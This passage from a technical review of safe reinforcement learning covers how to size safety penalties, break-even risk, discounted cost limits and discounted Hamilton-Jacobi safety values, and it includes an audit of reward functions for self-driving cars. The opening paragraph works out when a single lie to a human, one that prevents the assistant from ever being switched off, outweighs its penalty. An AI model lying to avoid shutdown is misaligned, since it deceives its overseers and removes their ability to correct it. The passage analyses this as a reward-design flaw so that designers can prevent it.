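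Suppose a single lie would stop the human from ever switching the assistant off, and the task reward afterwards is the same either way. The lie loses at most 2α3 + α4 + 2α5, counting any task reward lost in that round. Over a long future, it gains α1γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 2/3 this gain is 2α1, which Nayebi's first condition on the weights guarantees is larger than the loss. So at any γ of 2/3 or more, given enough rounds, the lie gains more than it loses for every choice of weights that passes the one-round test. With the example weights and γ = 0.99, it loses at most 13 and gains 693. A larger α1 increases the incentive to lie.

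A designer can avoid this by making each safety term a pure penalty, which is 0 when the assistant complies, negative when it does not, and 0 after a shutdown. If a fully compliant move is always available, complying now never forces a later penalty, and only the task reward can outweigh a violation. With a task reward between −1 and 1 and a weight of 1, the penalty for each violation must be larger than 2/(1 − γ), or 200 at γ = 0.99. This is the formula for K at the start of this section, with H = 0.

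If the safety terms can conflict, so that the assistant sometimes has to break one of them, a strict ranking requires much larger gaps between their penalties. The penalty for violating a term once must exceed the total discounted penalty for violating every lower-ranked term at every step forever. At γ = 0.99, the four penalties, from lowest rank to highest, must exceed 200, about 20,000, about 2 million and about 206 million. Even then, the ranking only resolves conflicts between different terms. If every path breaks the same term, the assistant will still break it once now to avoid breaking it many times later, however large the penalty.

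## Setting penalties when outcomes are random

The guarantees so far assume that each action has one fixed result, which is seldom true of real machines. The same pressure on the brakes can stop a car on a dry road and fail to stop it on ice, and an agent that cannot see the ice has to allow for both. Such an agent maximises its expected return, the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities, so a small chance of a violation lowers the expected return only slightly. A larger penalty makes the agent more cautious, but it will always accept a risk that is small enough.

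### Break-even risk

Suppose an agent can earn b a step for ever in complete safety, or take a single gamble at the start. With probability 1 − q the gamble succeeds and pays r a step for ever, where r is greater than b. With probability q it leads straight to an absorbing violation, which costs the one-off penalty K and pays nothing afterwards. The expected returns are

safe: b/(1 − γ)

gamble: (1 − q) r/(1 − γ) − qK

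Multiply both by 1 − γ and collect the terms in q. The agent gambles if

q < (r − b)/(r + K(1 − γ))

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. With r = 1, b = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, it is 5% at K = 100, 0.9% at K = 1,000 and 0.1% at K = 10,000. It never reaches zero, because the numerator does not depend on K. The penalty of 11.7, which kept the deterministic agent with a ten-step failure horizon perfectly safe, leaves a break-even risk of 9.0% here, compared with 10% with no penalty.

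To make this agent refuse a one-in-a-million chance of a violation, K must be about 10 million. The expected penalty is then 10, the same as the expected gain, but its standard deviation is about 10,000, which makes it hard to learn from. An agent that estimates the average penalty from experience needs around 100 million trials to reduce its standard error to 1.

Raising γ while K stays fixed makes this agent accept more risk. At K = 100, increasing γ from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the break-even risk from 5% to 9.1%, because a successful gamble is worth ten times as much while the penalty stays the same. A per-step penalty C avoids this, because the break-even risk is then (r − b)/(r + C) at every γ.

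The agent also accepts more risk when the violation is delayed. If a failed gamble still yields r for H steps before the violation, the break-even risk rises by a factor of 1/γ^H. At K = 100 and γ = 0.99, a delay of 10 steps raises it from 5% to 5.5%, and 100 steps raises it to 13.7%. With a delay of 299 steps or more, it exceeds 100%, so the agent accepts even a certain violation.

### Small risks at every step

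Many risks recur. A car that follows too closely runs a small risk every second, and it can drop back whenever it likes. Suppose that each risky step pays r and then leads to a violation with probability q, while each safe step pays b. If V is the value of taking the risk at every step, then

V = r + γ[(1 − q)V − qK]

Solve for V and compare it with b/(1 − γ). The agent takes the risk for ever if

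q < (r − b)/(γ(K + b/(1 − γ)))

The numerator is the extra reward from one risky step. The denominator is what a violation costs, namely the penalty and the whole safe future, discounted by one step. For the same r, b and γ as before, the thresholds are:

| K | Break-even risk, one gamble | Break-even risk per step | Chance of a violation in 1,000 steps at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.112% | 67% |
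| 11.7 | 9.0% | 0.099% | 63% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 0.053% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.91% | 0.0093% | 8.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.099% | 0.0010% | 1.0% |

The last column shows how the small per-step figures add up. If the agent runs forever, a violation is certain in every row. Discounting gives most of the violations little weight in the agent's objective because they happen so late.

### The stochastic bound and its gap condition

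In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline an extension of their lemma to random outcomes, leaving experiments on it to future work. For a chosen risk level p, they call an action p-safe if the agent can then keep the total probability of a violation below p, and p-irrecoverable otherwise. *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) sorts starting states in a similar way. Its safe set for a tolerance α consists of the states from which some policy can keep the agent safe with probability 1 − α. This set is the counterpart of the viability kernel for tasks with random outcomes.

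Thomas and colleagues also attach a probability to the failure horizon H. They assume that any p-irrecoverable action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q, whatever the agent does next. H is now counted from the action itself, so this version does not have the deterministic lemma's missing step.

An unsafe action then has a return of at most

[r_max − qγ^H (r_max + C)]/(1 − γ)

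This is the best possible return, less a discounted loss that occurs with probability q. A p-safe action may lead to a violation at once, but with probability below p, so its return is at least

[r_min − p(r_min + C)]/(1 − γ)

The p-safe action is certain to win if

qγ^H (C + r_max) − p(C + r_min) > r_max − r_min

and solving for C gives

C > [r_max(1 − qγ^H) − (1 − p) r_min]/(qγ^H − p)

The last step divides by qγ^H − p, which preserves the direction of the inequality only if that quantity is positive. According to the appendix, however, q cannot exceed p. If so, the divisor is negative and the inequality reverses. With rewards from 0 to 1, no positive C can then satisfy the condition.

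A designer who used the published formula would not notice this problem. The formula requires C to be greater than the threshold just derived, a second threshold that covers small penalties, and zero. For p = q = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, these are −1,036, 1.21 and 0, so C = 1.22 appears to be enough. Suppose the agent can choose between a safe option with a reward of 0.9 per step and a gamble with a reward of 1 per step but a 2% chance of an immediate violation. The gamble is p-irrecoverable and meets the assumption about q. Its expected return is 98 − 2.44, or about 95.6, compared with 90 for the safe option, so the agent takes the gamble.

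The remark about q is true only if some action has a lowest achievable risk of p or just above it. After such an action, a careful agent faces a total risk of about p, and the risk within H steps cannot be larger. If the task has no such action, q can be well above p, as it must be in the deterministic lemma, where an irrecoverable state leads to a violation with probability 1.

So the bound needs a gap. Every action must either be p-safe or lead to a violation within H steps with probability above p/γ^H. At p = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, that means above 1.106%. Once the gap exists, its width determines the size of the penalty:

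| q | C | K |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 124 |
| 0.1 | 11.3 | 1,130 |
| 0.05 | 27.1 | 2,710 |
| 0.02 | 121 | 12,100 |
| 0.012 | 1,160 | 116,000 |

Without the gap, an agent that discounts can prefer an unsafe action, so the gap is more than a weakness of the proof. Suppose one action carries a 0.95% risk of an immediate violation and another a 1.04% risk of a violation after ten steps, with all task rewards equal. At p = 0.01, only the first is p-safe. After discounting, however, the delayed risk counts as only 0.94%, so the agent prefers the second action, and raising the penalty strengthens the preference.

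Whether a gap exists depends on the task. A machine with a faulty valve that either holds or bursts may well have one, but a drone flying near a wall in gusty wind does not. The drone's risk varies smoothly with its distance from the wall, so some distance always gives a risk just above p.

Even with a gap, the result covers single choices, not whole paths. In the deterministic case, a string of safe actions made a safe path, but here the risks of p-safe actions can add up until a violation is likely. Take p = 0.01 and C = 1.24, and let the agent choose at every step between a safe reward of 0.2 and a reward of 1 with a 0.5% risk of a violation. The risky action is p-safe because the agent could take it once and then stop. But the agent keeps taking it, because doing so at every step is worth about 25.8, compared with 20 for always choosing the safe reward. The chance of a violation passes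 one half after 139 steps.

A designer might try to limit the total over a whole path, as Jiang, Mai and colleagues do for costs. They include the cost so far in the agent's state and penalise only paths that break the constraint. In this example, their method would not penalise the agent for risks it took and survived unless the program also recorded those risks.

### Tasks with a smallest possible risk

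The guarantee for whole paths comes back if p is zero. Suppose that every action either lets the agent avoid all risk from then on, or leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. The condition becomes

C > (r_max − r_min)/(qγ^H) − r_max

This is the deterministic formula with qγ^H in place of γ^H. If K exceeds this bound, an optimal agent that starts with a risk-free action available never takes a risk, as in the deterministic case. With rewards from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, K must exceed 121 if the smallest risk is 50% and about 11,000 if it is 1%.

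A task with finitely many states always has such a q, although it may be tiny. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) looks for the best safe policy for switching between controllers. The paper adjusts the reward by the least probability of any path of length n to extend its penalty result from deterministic systems to random ones. That probability is at least the smallest non-zero transition probability raised to the power n. For ten-step paths and a smallest non-zero transition probability of 0.1, this bound is one in ten billion. With q set to that bound and H set to 10, the formula above requires a K of about 1.1 trillion at γ = 0.99.

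The number is useless as a penalty setting, but it explains how every finite task in which safety is possible can have a finite penalty that stops the agent from taking a risk, even though no single finite penalty does so in every task.

### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues study undiscounted tasks that always end at a goal or in an unsafe state. They call a policy safe if, whatever the starting point, no other policy has a lower probability of ending in an unsafe state. This weaker notion of safety also makes sense when no policy can avoid all risk, but a policy that meets it may still fail often.

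The penalty depends on two properties of the task. The diameter, D, is the largest expected number of steps before an episode ends, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. The controllability, written κ here because C already stands for the per-step penalty, measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. Each pair of policies has a starting state in which their chances of ending safely differ most, and κ is the smallest of these maximum differences over all pairs.

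The penalty for entering an unsafe state must then exceed

(r_max − r_min) D/κ

and must also be worse than the worst ordinary reward. The reason is a comparison of gains and losses. An agent that gives up the safest policy for a riskier one raises its chance of failure by at least κ, which costs it at least κ times the penalty. Its other rewards can improve by at most (r_max − r_min) D.

The reward range in the formula has to include 0, because an episode collects no reward after it ends. If every move has a reward of −1 and the designer takes the range to be zero, the formula gives almost no penalty, and the agent heads for the nearest ending, safe or unsafe. The algorithm of Nangue Tasse and colleagues avoids this by starting both reward bounds at 0. The definition of κ also fails if two different policies are equally safe, as when two routes lead to the same goal. Their difference in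 safety is zero, so κ is zero and the formula is undefined. Nangue Tasse and colleagues leave such pairs out in their example. Taking the smallest non-zero difference does the same, and the argument above still works.

With these repairs, a penalty above the threshold is enough. The other half of their theorem, that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for every task reward, is false. The earlier chain is a counterexample because its reward favoured safety.

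The random version of their chain also contradicts the claim, even with the rewards they chose. From the start state, one action aims for a middle state on the way to the goal and the other aims for the unsafe state. With probability x, the agent gets the result of the action it did not choose. From the middle state, each move reaches the goal with probability 1 − x and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Every move gives a reward of −1, except that a move into the unsafe state incurs the penalty instead.

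The route through the middle state takes 1 + 1/(1 − x) moves on average. For x below one half, the careful action is better exactly when the penalty exceeds this average. With D = 2 and κ = 1 − 2x, the formula gives 2/(1 − 2x).

| x | Formula | Smallest penalty for the chain's own rewards | Smallest penalty for all rewards from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.11 | 2.24 |
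| 0.25 | 4 | 2.33 | 2.83 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 2.67 | 4.67 |

At x = 0.25, a penalty of 3 is below the formula's threshold, yet the agent follows the safest policy available. That policy still ends in the unsafe state a quarter of the time, and no penalty can make the agent safer.

The last column gives the penalty that works for every task reward in the range, including one that gives −1 for reaching the middle state by the careful action and 0 for reaching it by the other. This penalty is larger than the chain's own rewards require, but still smaller than the formula's, except at x = 0. The formula does get the trend right. As x approaches one half, the choice of action hardly affects the risk, so the penalty needed to make the agent choose the careful action grows without limit.

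The diameter D and κ both matter. With the diameter alone, the penalty would be 2, which is too small for every x between 0 and one half. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also found that the diameter alone did worst in their comparison. Their learning algorithm nevertheless leaves κ out, because estimating it requires the failure probability of every policy in every state. It uses the difference between the lowest and highest estimated values as a stand-in for the reward range times D. They argue that κ is 1 in deterministic tasks with a reachable safe goal, and that in random tasks the penalty will gradually rise with every accidental failure. This is a reasonable heuristic, but the theorem does not cover it.

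Later versions of the work no longer give an exact threshold. In a 2024 workshop poster, Nangue Tasse and colleagues define the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that leads to safe optimal policies regardless of task rewards. They give lower and upper bounds on it instead of a formula, and state that estimating it accurately is NP-hard, so an efficient method that works for every task is unlikely to exist. Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, keep the same rule for learning the penalty. In the abstract, they support the rule with experiments and do not claim an exact threshold.

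### Auditing an existing reward function

A designer can also run the break-even calculation in reverse, to find how much risk a finished reward function allows. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) did this for published work on self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They collected 19 publications, studied 10 closely and could estimate the necessary returns for 9.

The audit compares a car that reaches its destination, one that drives well until it crashes halfway, and one that stays parked. People would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain collision, so a sound reward function should give the parked car a higher return than the crash. Only 2 of the 9 reward functions did, while the other 7 gave the crash a higher return.

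The 2 that passed could still tolerate far too much risk, so Knox and colleagues also worked out the point at which each function is indifferent between driving and staying parked. If G is the return of a drive, the break-even probability of a crash is

[G(success) − G(parked)]/[G(success) − G(crash)]

For a gamble taken once at the start, the formula is the same as before. Knox and colleagues convert it into a distance. If the function's indifference point is n successful trips per crash, and each crash happens halfway through a trip, the car covers n + 0.5 trip lengths per collision.

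For example, suppose a reward function gives 10 points per kilometre, deducts 100 for a collision and gives nothing to a parked car. A one-kilometre trip is worth 10 if it succeeds and −95 if it ends in a crash halfway. The break-even risk is 10/105, or 9.5%, which means 9.5 successful trips per crash, or 10 kilometres per collision. For a reward of this kind, dividing the penalty by the reward per kilometre gives the same distance. To demand a million kilometres between collisions, the designer would need a penalty of 10 million.

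Knox and colleagues compared 9 reward functions with estimates of how far American drivers travel between police-reported collisions. Drivers aged 16 and 17 travel the shortest distance. To estimate the collision rate of a drunk driver of that age, the researchers multiplied the rate by 37. Even under the strictest reward function, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager, or 74,000 times as often as a sober driver of the same age.

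Knox and colleagues call the human figures very rough. One of the reward functions also came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. Police reports miss many minor collisions, so human drivers crash more often than the figures show. But underreporting seems unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

Their calculations leave out discounting, which they treat as part of the solution method and not of the task, although nearly all the publications trained their agents with it. Discounting can reverse the result. If the one-kilometre trip in the example takes 1,000 steps and γ is 0.99, the rewards before a crash at step 500 are worth 0.99 in total at the start of the trip, and the penalty of 100 is worth only 0.66. The trip therefore has a positive return and beats staying parked, although its return without discounting is −95. The agent would still brake at step 499 if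 it could, because braking earns more, but it would set out rather than stay parked even if it could not avoid the collision. An auditor should therefore calculate the return both without discounting, to check what the designer has asked for, and with the γ used in training, to check what the agent will pursue.

Published papers often don't give enough information to do this. Only 1 of the 10 publications fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step, and Knox and colleagues had to ask the other 9 papers' authors for the missing details.

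One objection is that a realistic collision penalty would stop the agent from learning. If the penalty is set so that driving is worthwhile only with at least a million kilometres between crashes, an agent that crashes every 10 kilometres correctly learns not to drive, and so never improves. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but reject a lenient reward function as the solution. The largest penalty under which an agent will still drive depends on its current skill, so a penalty that suits a beginner is too small for a competent driver. They suggest applying the full penalty to a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

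This probably explains much of what the audit found. The researchers behind 8 of the publications told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their reward function, and in every case they had adjusted it by trial and error until the agent learned to behave acceptably. A weight chosen this way reflects what helped an unskilled agent learn, and researchers can choose it without working out what collision rate it implies.

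*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no general framework for validating the reward functions of self-driving cars other than the manual checks of Knox and colleagues. It describes these checks as hard to apply, since nobody can check in every traffic situation whether the reward encourages bad behaviour, and proposes starting from programs that generate critical traffic scenarios automatically. The break-even test would suit such a program because it needs only three returns per scenario. The penalty is weakest in the scenario with the fewest kilometres per collision.

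## Setting a limit on discounted safety costs

A penalty sets how much reward the agent loses for unsafe behaviour, and the agent then takes whatever level of risk maximises its expected return. A designer who already knows how much risk is acceptable can set a limit instead. The usual model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, which gives each step a cost as well as a reward. The agent maximises its expected return while keeping the expected discounted sum of the costs at or below a limit d.

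The simplest cost is 1 at the first violation and 0 at every other step. The discounted cost of a path is then γ^T if the first violation comes at step T, and 0 if there is no violation. The discounted risk is the average of this cost over all possible paths. At γ = 0.99, an immediate violation adds its full probability to the discounted risk, but one 100 steps later adds only 37% of its probability. The chance of a violation can therefore exceed 1% even when the discounted risk is limited to 1%.

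### What a discounted limit permits

Suppose an agent has a chance h of failing at every step, starting with step 1. Its discounted risk R satisfies R = γ[h + (1 − h)R], because after one step the agent has either failed or is back where it began. Solving for R gives

R = γh/(1 − γ + γh)

For h = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the discounted risk is 0.090, or 0.091 if the first chance of failure comes at step 0. Yet the agent has a 50% chance of failing by step 693 and a 99.3% chance by step 5,000, and it is certain to fail eventually.

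The same formula shows how large a constant risk a limit allows:

h = d(1 − γ)/(γ(1 − d))

With d = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the agent may run a risk of 1 in 9,801 at every step for ever.

A discounted limit can even permit a planned crash. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that is certain to crash at step 459 has a discounted risk of 0.99^459, or about 0.0099, which is just below a limit of 0.01. If reckless driving earns enough reward, the best policy under this limit is to drive recklessly for 458 steps and then crash.

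The designer can rule out this plan by applying the limit in every state the agent reaches, not just at the start. By step 400 the crash is 59 steps away and the discounted risk is 0.55, far over the limit. Massiani and colleagues similarly state their limit for every state in the viability kernel. The constant risk of 1 in 9,801 still meets the limit, because the discounted risk is the same at every step until the agent fails.

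### A guarantee for a fixed number of steps

A discounted limit does guarantee something about the near future. Every path that fails by step N has a discounted cost of at least γ^N. The discounted risk is therefore at least γ^N times the probability of failing by step N. If the discounted risk is at most d, then

probability of failure by step N ≤ d/γ^N

At γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, the probability of failure is at most 2.7% by step 100, 7.5% by step 200 and 20% by step 300. The bound reaches 100% at about step 458 and is uninformative after that. No tighter bound is possible without more information, because a policy that fails with probability d/γ^N at exactly step N, and never otherwise, has a discounted risk of exactly d.

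If the limit holds in every state the agent reaches before a violation, the designer can apply the bound repeatedly. An agent that has not yet failed then has at most a 2.7% chance of failing in the next 100 steps, and at most a 24% chance over 1,000 steps. A limit that holds only at the start gives no guarantee over 1,000 steps.

The designer can rearrange the bound to choose a limit for a mission of N steps. If the acceptable probability of failure is p, the limit should be d = pγ^N. The table shows the limits for an acceptable 1% chance of failure in 1,000 steps. The last two columns give the largest constant risk that each limit allows and the chance of failure that risk produces over the mission.

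| γ for costs | Limit d | Constant risk allowed per step | Failure within 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00000043 | 1 in 229 million | 0.0004% |
| 0.999 | 0.0037 | 1 in 271,000 | 0.37% |
| 0.9999 | 0.0090 | 1 in 1.1 million | 0.09% |

All three limits guarantee the required 1%, but they are stricter than necessary for an agent whose risk is constant. This excess strictness is smallest when the effective horizon is about as long as the mission, here γ = 0.999. Even then, such an agent has to be about 2.7 times safer than the 1% requirement, because the limit must also cover a policy that takes all its risk at the last step.

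The guarantee also depends on what the expectation averages over. Many programs average the cost over all starting states, so a limit of 0.01 allows one start in a hundred to lead to an immediate, certain violation, as long as the other 99 are perfectly safe.

### Why a limit of zero is different

With a limit of exactly zero, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are allowed. Every violation at a finite step has a positive discounted cost, however small, so the discounted risk is zero only if the probability of ever failing is zero.

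Massiani and colleagues show that the problem then reduces to an ordinary one without a cost limit. The designer removes every state outside the viability kernel and every action that leaves it, and the agent maximises reward over what remains. In the deterministic tasks they study, some optimal policy chooses a fixed action in each state, and that policy does not depend on where the agent is likely to start. A large enough finite penalty gives the same policy.

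None of this carries over to a limit above zero. Massiani and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a tiny example in which γ is 0.1 and the limit is 0.01. The agent starts in a safe state, where it can stay for no reward or move to a forbidden state for a reward of 1. In their calculation, the reward and the safety cost each have a weight of 0.1. A penalty p comes one step later and has a weight of 0.01. If the agent makes the move with probability θ, then

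expected return = 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p)

discounted risk = 0.1θ

The limit of 0.01 allows θ to be at most 0.1. Without a penalty, the agent gains from every increase in θ, so the best policy within the limit makes the forbidden move exactly 10% of the time.

No penalty reliably produces that policy. The agent does best by always making the move if p is below 10, and by never making it if p is above 10. At p = 10 the expected return is zero for every θ, so 10% is no better than 0% or 100%. An agent that always moves is therefore still optimal for the penalised task, even though its discounted risk is 0.1, ten times the limit.

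The strong duality theorem guarantees that, at some penalty, at least one optimal policy for the penalised task also solves the limited one. In this example that penalty is 10. But other policies tie with it at that penalty, and the theorem does not guarantee that the learning program will find the right one. The penalty also does not depend on the limit. It would still be 10 if the limit were 0.001, although the agent should then make the move only 1% of the time.

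Many programs adjust the penalty during training, raising it when the measured cost is over the limit and lowering it when the cost is under. In this example, such a program would switch between always moving and never moving as the penalty crossed 10. The average cost over training might meet the limit, but the policy saved at the end could be one that always moves or one that never moves.

The calculation by Massiani and colleagues covers only one choice. If an agent that stays put can choose again at the next step, the limit allows a violation probability of 1/11 each time instead of 1/10. An agent that takes this risk at every step is more likely than not to have failed by step 8, yet it satisfies the 1% limit on discounted risk because, at γ = 0.1, a violation two steps away counts for only a hundredth of its probability.

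If every action carries some risk, no policy can meet a limit of zero. Massiani and colleagues recommend a limit above zero in that case, and expect a penalty to make the agent's policy worse than necessary. A limit of zero is also hard to apply to learned estimates, which are almost never exactly zero, so *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) allows a small positive tolerance. For a discounted estimate, the finite-time bound then applies again, with the tolerance as d.

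### Limits on averages, probabilities and single steps

If a violation ends the task, it can happen only once, so the expected number of violations equals the probability of a violation. Thomas and colleagues use this equality in their appendix on random outcomes, where they add up violations without discounting to get the probability of ever being unsafe. If violations can recur, the two quantities differ.

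Suppose one policy has 50 violations in one of every 100 runs and none in the rest, while another has a single violation in half of its runs. Both average 0.5 violations a run, so a limit on expected cost does not distinguish between them. But the probability of any violation in a run is 1% for the first policy and 50% for the second. Expected cost is the better measure if the harm adds up, as with scratches on a machine's paint. If a single violation would ruin the run, the designer should limit the probability of any violation.

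Li and colleagues object to expected-cost limits because such limits let the agent break the safety rule in particular states as long as the average cost is low enough. They require that, with high probability, the agent satisfy the rule at every state it visits. If a designer instead allows a small probability of violation at each step, the agent faces the constant risk described at the start of this section and eventually fails.

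Li and colleagues ran experiments on a simulated running robot with a speed limit. In one set of tasks, the limit is 1.5 and the robot has to work out from its reward which speed to run at, between 0 and 3. When the target speed is above 1.5, running at that speed breaks the limit. The researchers compared their method with a standard method that had no safety component and with a version of that standard method that limited expected cost. Limiting expected cost reduced violations but did not bring them close to zero. Their own method kept violations near zero and still earned competitive rewards.

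The results do not show that the type of limit made the difference. Li and colleagues ran only three random seeds, and their method also replaces any action it judges unsafe, which the version with an expected-cost limit does not do. Their safety estimate also has a weakness in this task, because it counts only the first violation. Once the robot is over the speed limit, the safety value is 0 whatever the robot does next, so the estimate gives it no direct reason to slow down.

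### The discounted safety Bellman equation

All of these limits require an estimate of how safe a state is in the long run. One way to get it comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method in control theory for finding the states from which a system can avoid danger or reach a target. Let g(s) be the safety margin in state s, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. It is positive when the agent is safe and negative during a violation. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin on the whole future path, if the agent acts to keep that smallest margin as large as possible. In a deterministic task it satisfies

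V(s) = min{g(s), max V(s′)}

where the maximum is over the agent's actions and s′ is the state that follows. The equation takes the worst margin on the path instead of a sum, so a long stretch of safe driving cannot make up for one collision.

This equation is hard to learn from because it has many solutions. For example, suppose no margin is ever below −10 and a program starts with the estimate V = −100 in every state. The right-hand side is then also −100 everywhere, so the error is zero and the program never corrects its estimate.

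Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem with a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), max V(s′)}

Each update now mixes in the actual margin, which pulls a wrong estimate towards the correct value. Every full round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. This property is called contraction, and it ensures that there is only one solution. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the original equation's lack of contraction as the reason for the discount.

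The discount has a price, because the solution is no longer the worst margin. Take the earlier car, 48 metres from the pedestrian. Under full braking its distances are 48, 28, 13 and 3 metres, and it would stop 2 metres past the pedestrian. The undiscounted safety value is −2. Its discounted value is

48 − 20γ − 15γ² − 10γ³ − 5γ⁴

This is −1.0 at γ = 0.99, but 7.3 at γ = 0.9 and 27.8 at γ = 0.6. For any γ below about 0.98, the car appears safe although a collision is only four steps away. With plain safe and unsafe labels, as in the method of Xue and colleagues, γ would only need to exceed 0.84. The distance guides learning better than these labels do, but the large early distances can outweigh the small negative one at the end.

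The error from discounting always makes a state look safer than it is. The equation combines the present margin with a minimum that can never exceed it, so discounting can raise the value but not lower it. If a designer solves the equation exactly, a negative value proves that a violation is unavoidable. To conclude from a positive value that a violation is avoidable, the designer must also know that γ is high enough.

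### γ as the chance that the episode continues

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes γ in this equation as the probability that an episode continues. The episode ends now with probability 1 − γ, in which case only the present margin counts. Otherwise, the future counts as well.

Li and colleagues make this exact for a probabilistic version. Their safety discount factor, γ, is separate from the discount factor for reward. If an episode has a probability of 1 − γ of ending after each step, whatever the agent does, their discounted safety value is the probability that the agent has no violation before the episode ends. If the first violation would come at step T, the episode lasts until then with probability γ^T, so the probability of a violation before the episode ends is the expected value of γ^T. This is the discounted risk, and the safety value is 1 minus it.

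A limit d on discounted risk caps the agent's chance of failing before a random ending. At γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01, that chance may be at most 1%, and the ending comes after 99 steps on average. The agent with a constant risk of 0.001 per step has a 9% chance of failing before that ending. If the real machine has no such ending, this figure is a poor measure of its eventual safety.

### What happens as γ approaches 1

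If γ is the chance of continuing, the estimate approaches the probability of staying safe forever as γ approaches 1. Li and colleagues prove this for any fixed policy. Their proof splits the future at some step N, after which the probability of still being safe has almost reached its final value. The steps before N have a total weight of at most N(1 − γ), which shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so the estimate approaches that final value.

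The theorem gives no rate, since N depends on the policy. With a constant risk of 0.001 per step, the true probability of staying safe forever is 0, but the discounted estimate is 0.91 at γ = 0.99, 0.50 at γ = 0.999, 0.09 at γ = 0.9999 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99999. The estimate becomes accurate only when 1 − γ is much smaller than the risk per step. For any fixed γ below 1, a small enough constant risk gives an estimate close to 1, even though failure is eventually certain.

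A result about each fixed policy also does not guarantee that the safest policy at a given γ is close to the safest policy overall. Suppose the agent can choose how much coolant the leaking machine starts with, and that n litres last n steps. Every choice ends in failure, so the true probability of staying safe is 0. But the discounted safety value is 1 − γ^n, which approaches 1 as the agent adds coolant, so its supremum is 1 at every γ below 1. This cannot happen in a task with finitely many states and actions, because only finitely many policies need comparing.

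*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) proves contraction for its own discounted equation and notes that the equation approaches the undiscounted one as γ approaches 1. This convergence is again a result about the limit, so a designer cannot use it to determine whether a γ of 0.99 is high enough for a particular car.

Chen and colleagues point out that learning is stable in this approach because γ is below 1, but the estimate is accurate only as γ approaches 1. They use two settings, λ and δ, instead of one. Their program looks ahead a random number of steps, averaging 1/(1 − λ), and takes the worst safety signal it finds. The setting δ controls how often the program also uses its current estimate of the signals beyond those steps. Any δ below 1 makes the update a contraction, and they prove that the solution approaches the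 true worst signal as λ approaches 1, even if δ stays fixed.

Chen and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid robot that had to keep its balance on flat ground. With λ = 0.99, their program classed 0.2% of the doomed states as safe. The discounted method of Fisac and colleagues, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99 during training, classed 49% of them as safe. On a real robot, the figures were 20% and 45%. When Chen and colleagues set λ to 0, so that their program looked only one step ahead, it classed 47% of the doomed states as safe in simulation, so the discount was probably not the main cause of the errors. They blame one-step updates, which carry information about a fall to earlier states only one step at a time.

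Other researchers have changed the form of the discount. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises Fisac and colleagues for adding their discount ad hoc. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply each future margin by a discount and take the smallest result, so in discrete steps the value of a path is the minimum of γ^t g(s_t) over all t. Multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign, so a doomed state has a negative value at every γ. The car's value is −2γ⁴, or −1.9 at γ = 0.99 and −0.26 at γ = 0.6. El-Hajj and colleagues prove that their equation is also a contraction, so this method does not need γ to approach 1.

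Their method has a practical difficulty when time is unlimited. If a path is safe forever, its discounted margins shrink towards zero, so every safe state has a value of 0. A state with a violation far ahead has a value only slightly below 0. With a margin of −1 at the violation and γ = 0.6, a failure 20 steps away gives −0.00004. A neural network with an error of 0.01 cannot distinguish this from 0, although an exact calculation can. A high γ is therefore still useful for precision, though it is no longer needed to get the sign right.

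In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) avoid discounting by fixing the number of steps. The safety value at the last step is the margin, and their program works backwards from there. Knowing this final value rules out false solutions, such as a value of −100 everywhere. The result covers only the chosen period, so a state that passes may still be bound to fail later.

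### A separate discount factor for safety

The designer can discount costs at a different rate from rewards. A higher γ for costs gives distant violations more weight without changing the value of the task, but it also makes the trade-off between reward and cost change over time. With γ = 0.99 for rewards and 0.999 for costs, a cost 100 steps away has 2.5 times as much weight relative to a reward at the same step as it has at the start. The best policy may therefore depend on how many steps have passed as well as the current state. A limit of zero avoids this problem because it allows the same policies at every γ.

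Designers have sometimes chosen a much lower γ for safety. Thomas and colleagues used γ = 0.99 for their own algorithm and compared it with several methods that estimate discounted risk separately. For these risk estimates, they tried γ values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and chose 0.6 for three of the four simulated robots and 0.5 for the other, so the effective horizon was at most 2.5 steps. They tuned this γ and a threshold for acceptable risk for *Recovery RL*, then reused both for the other methods.

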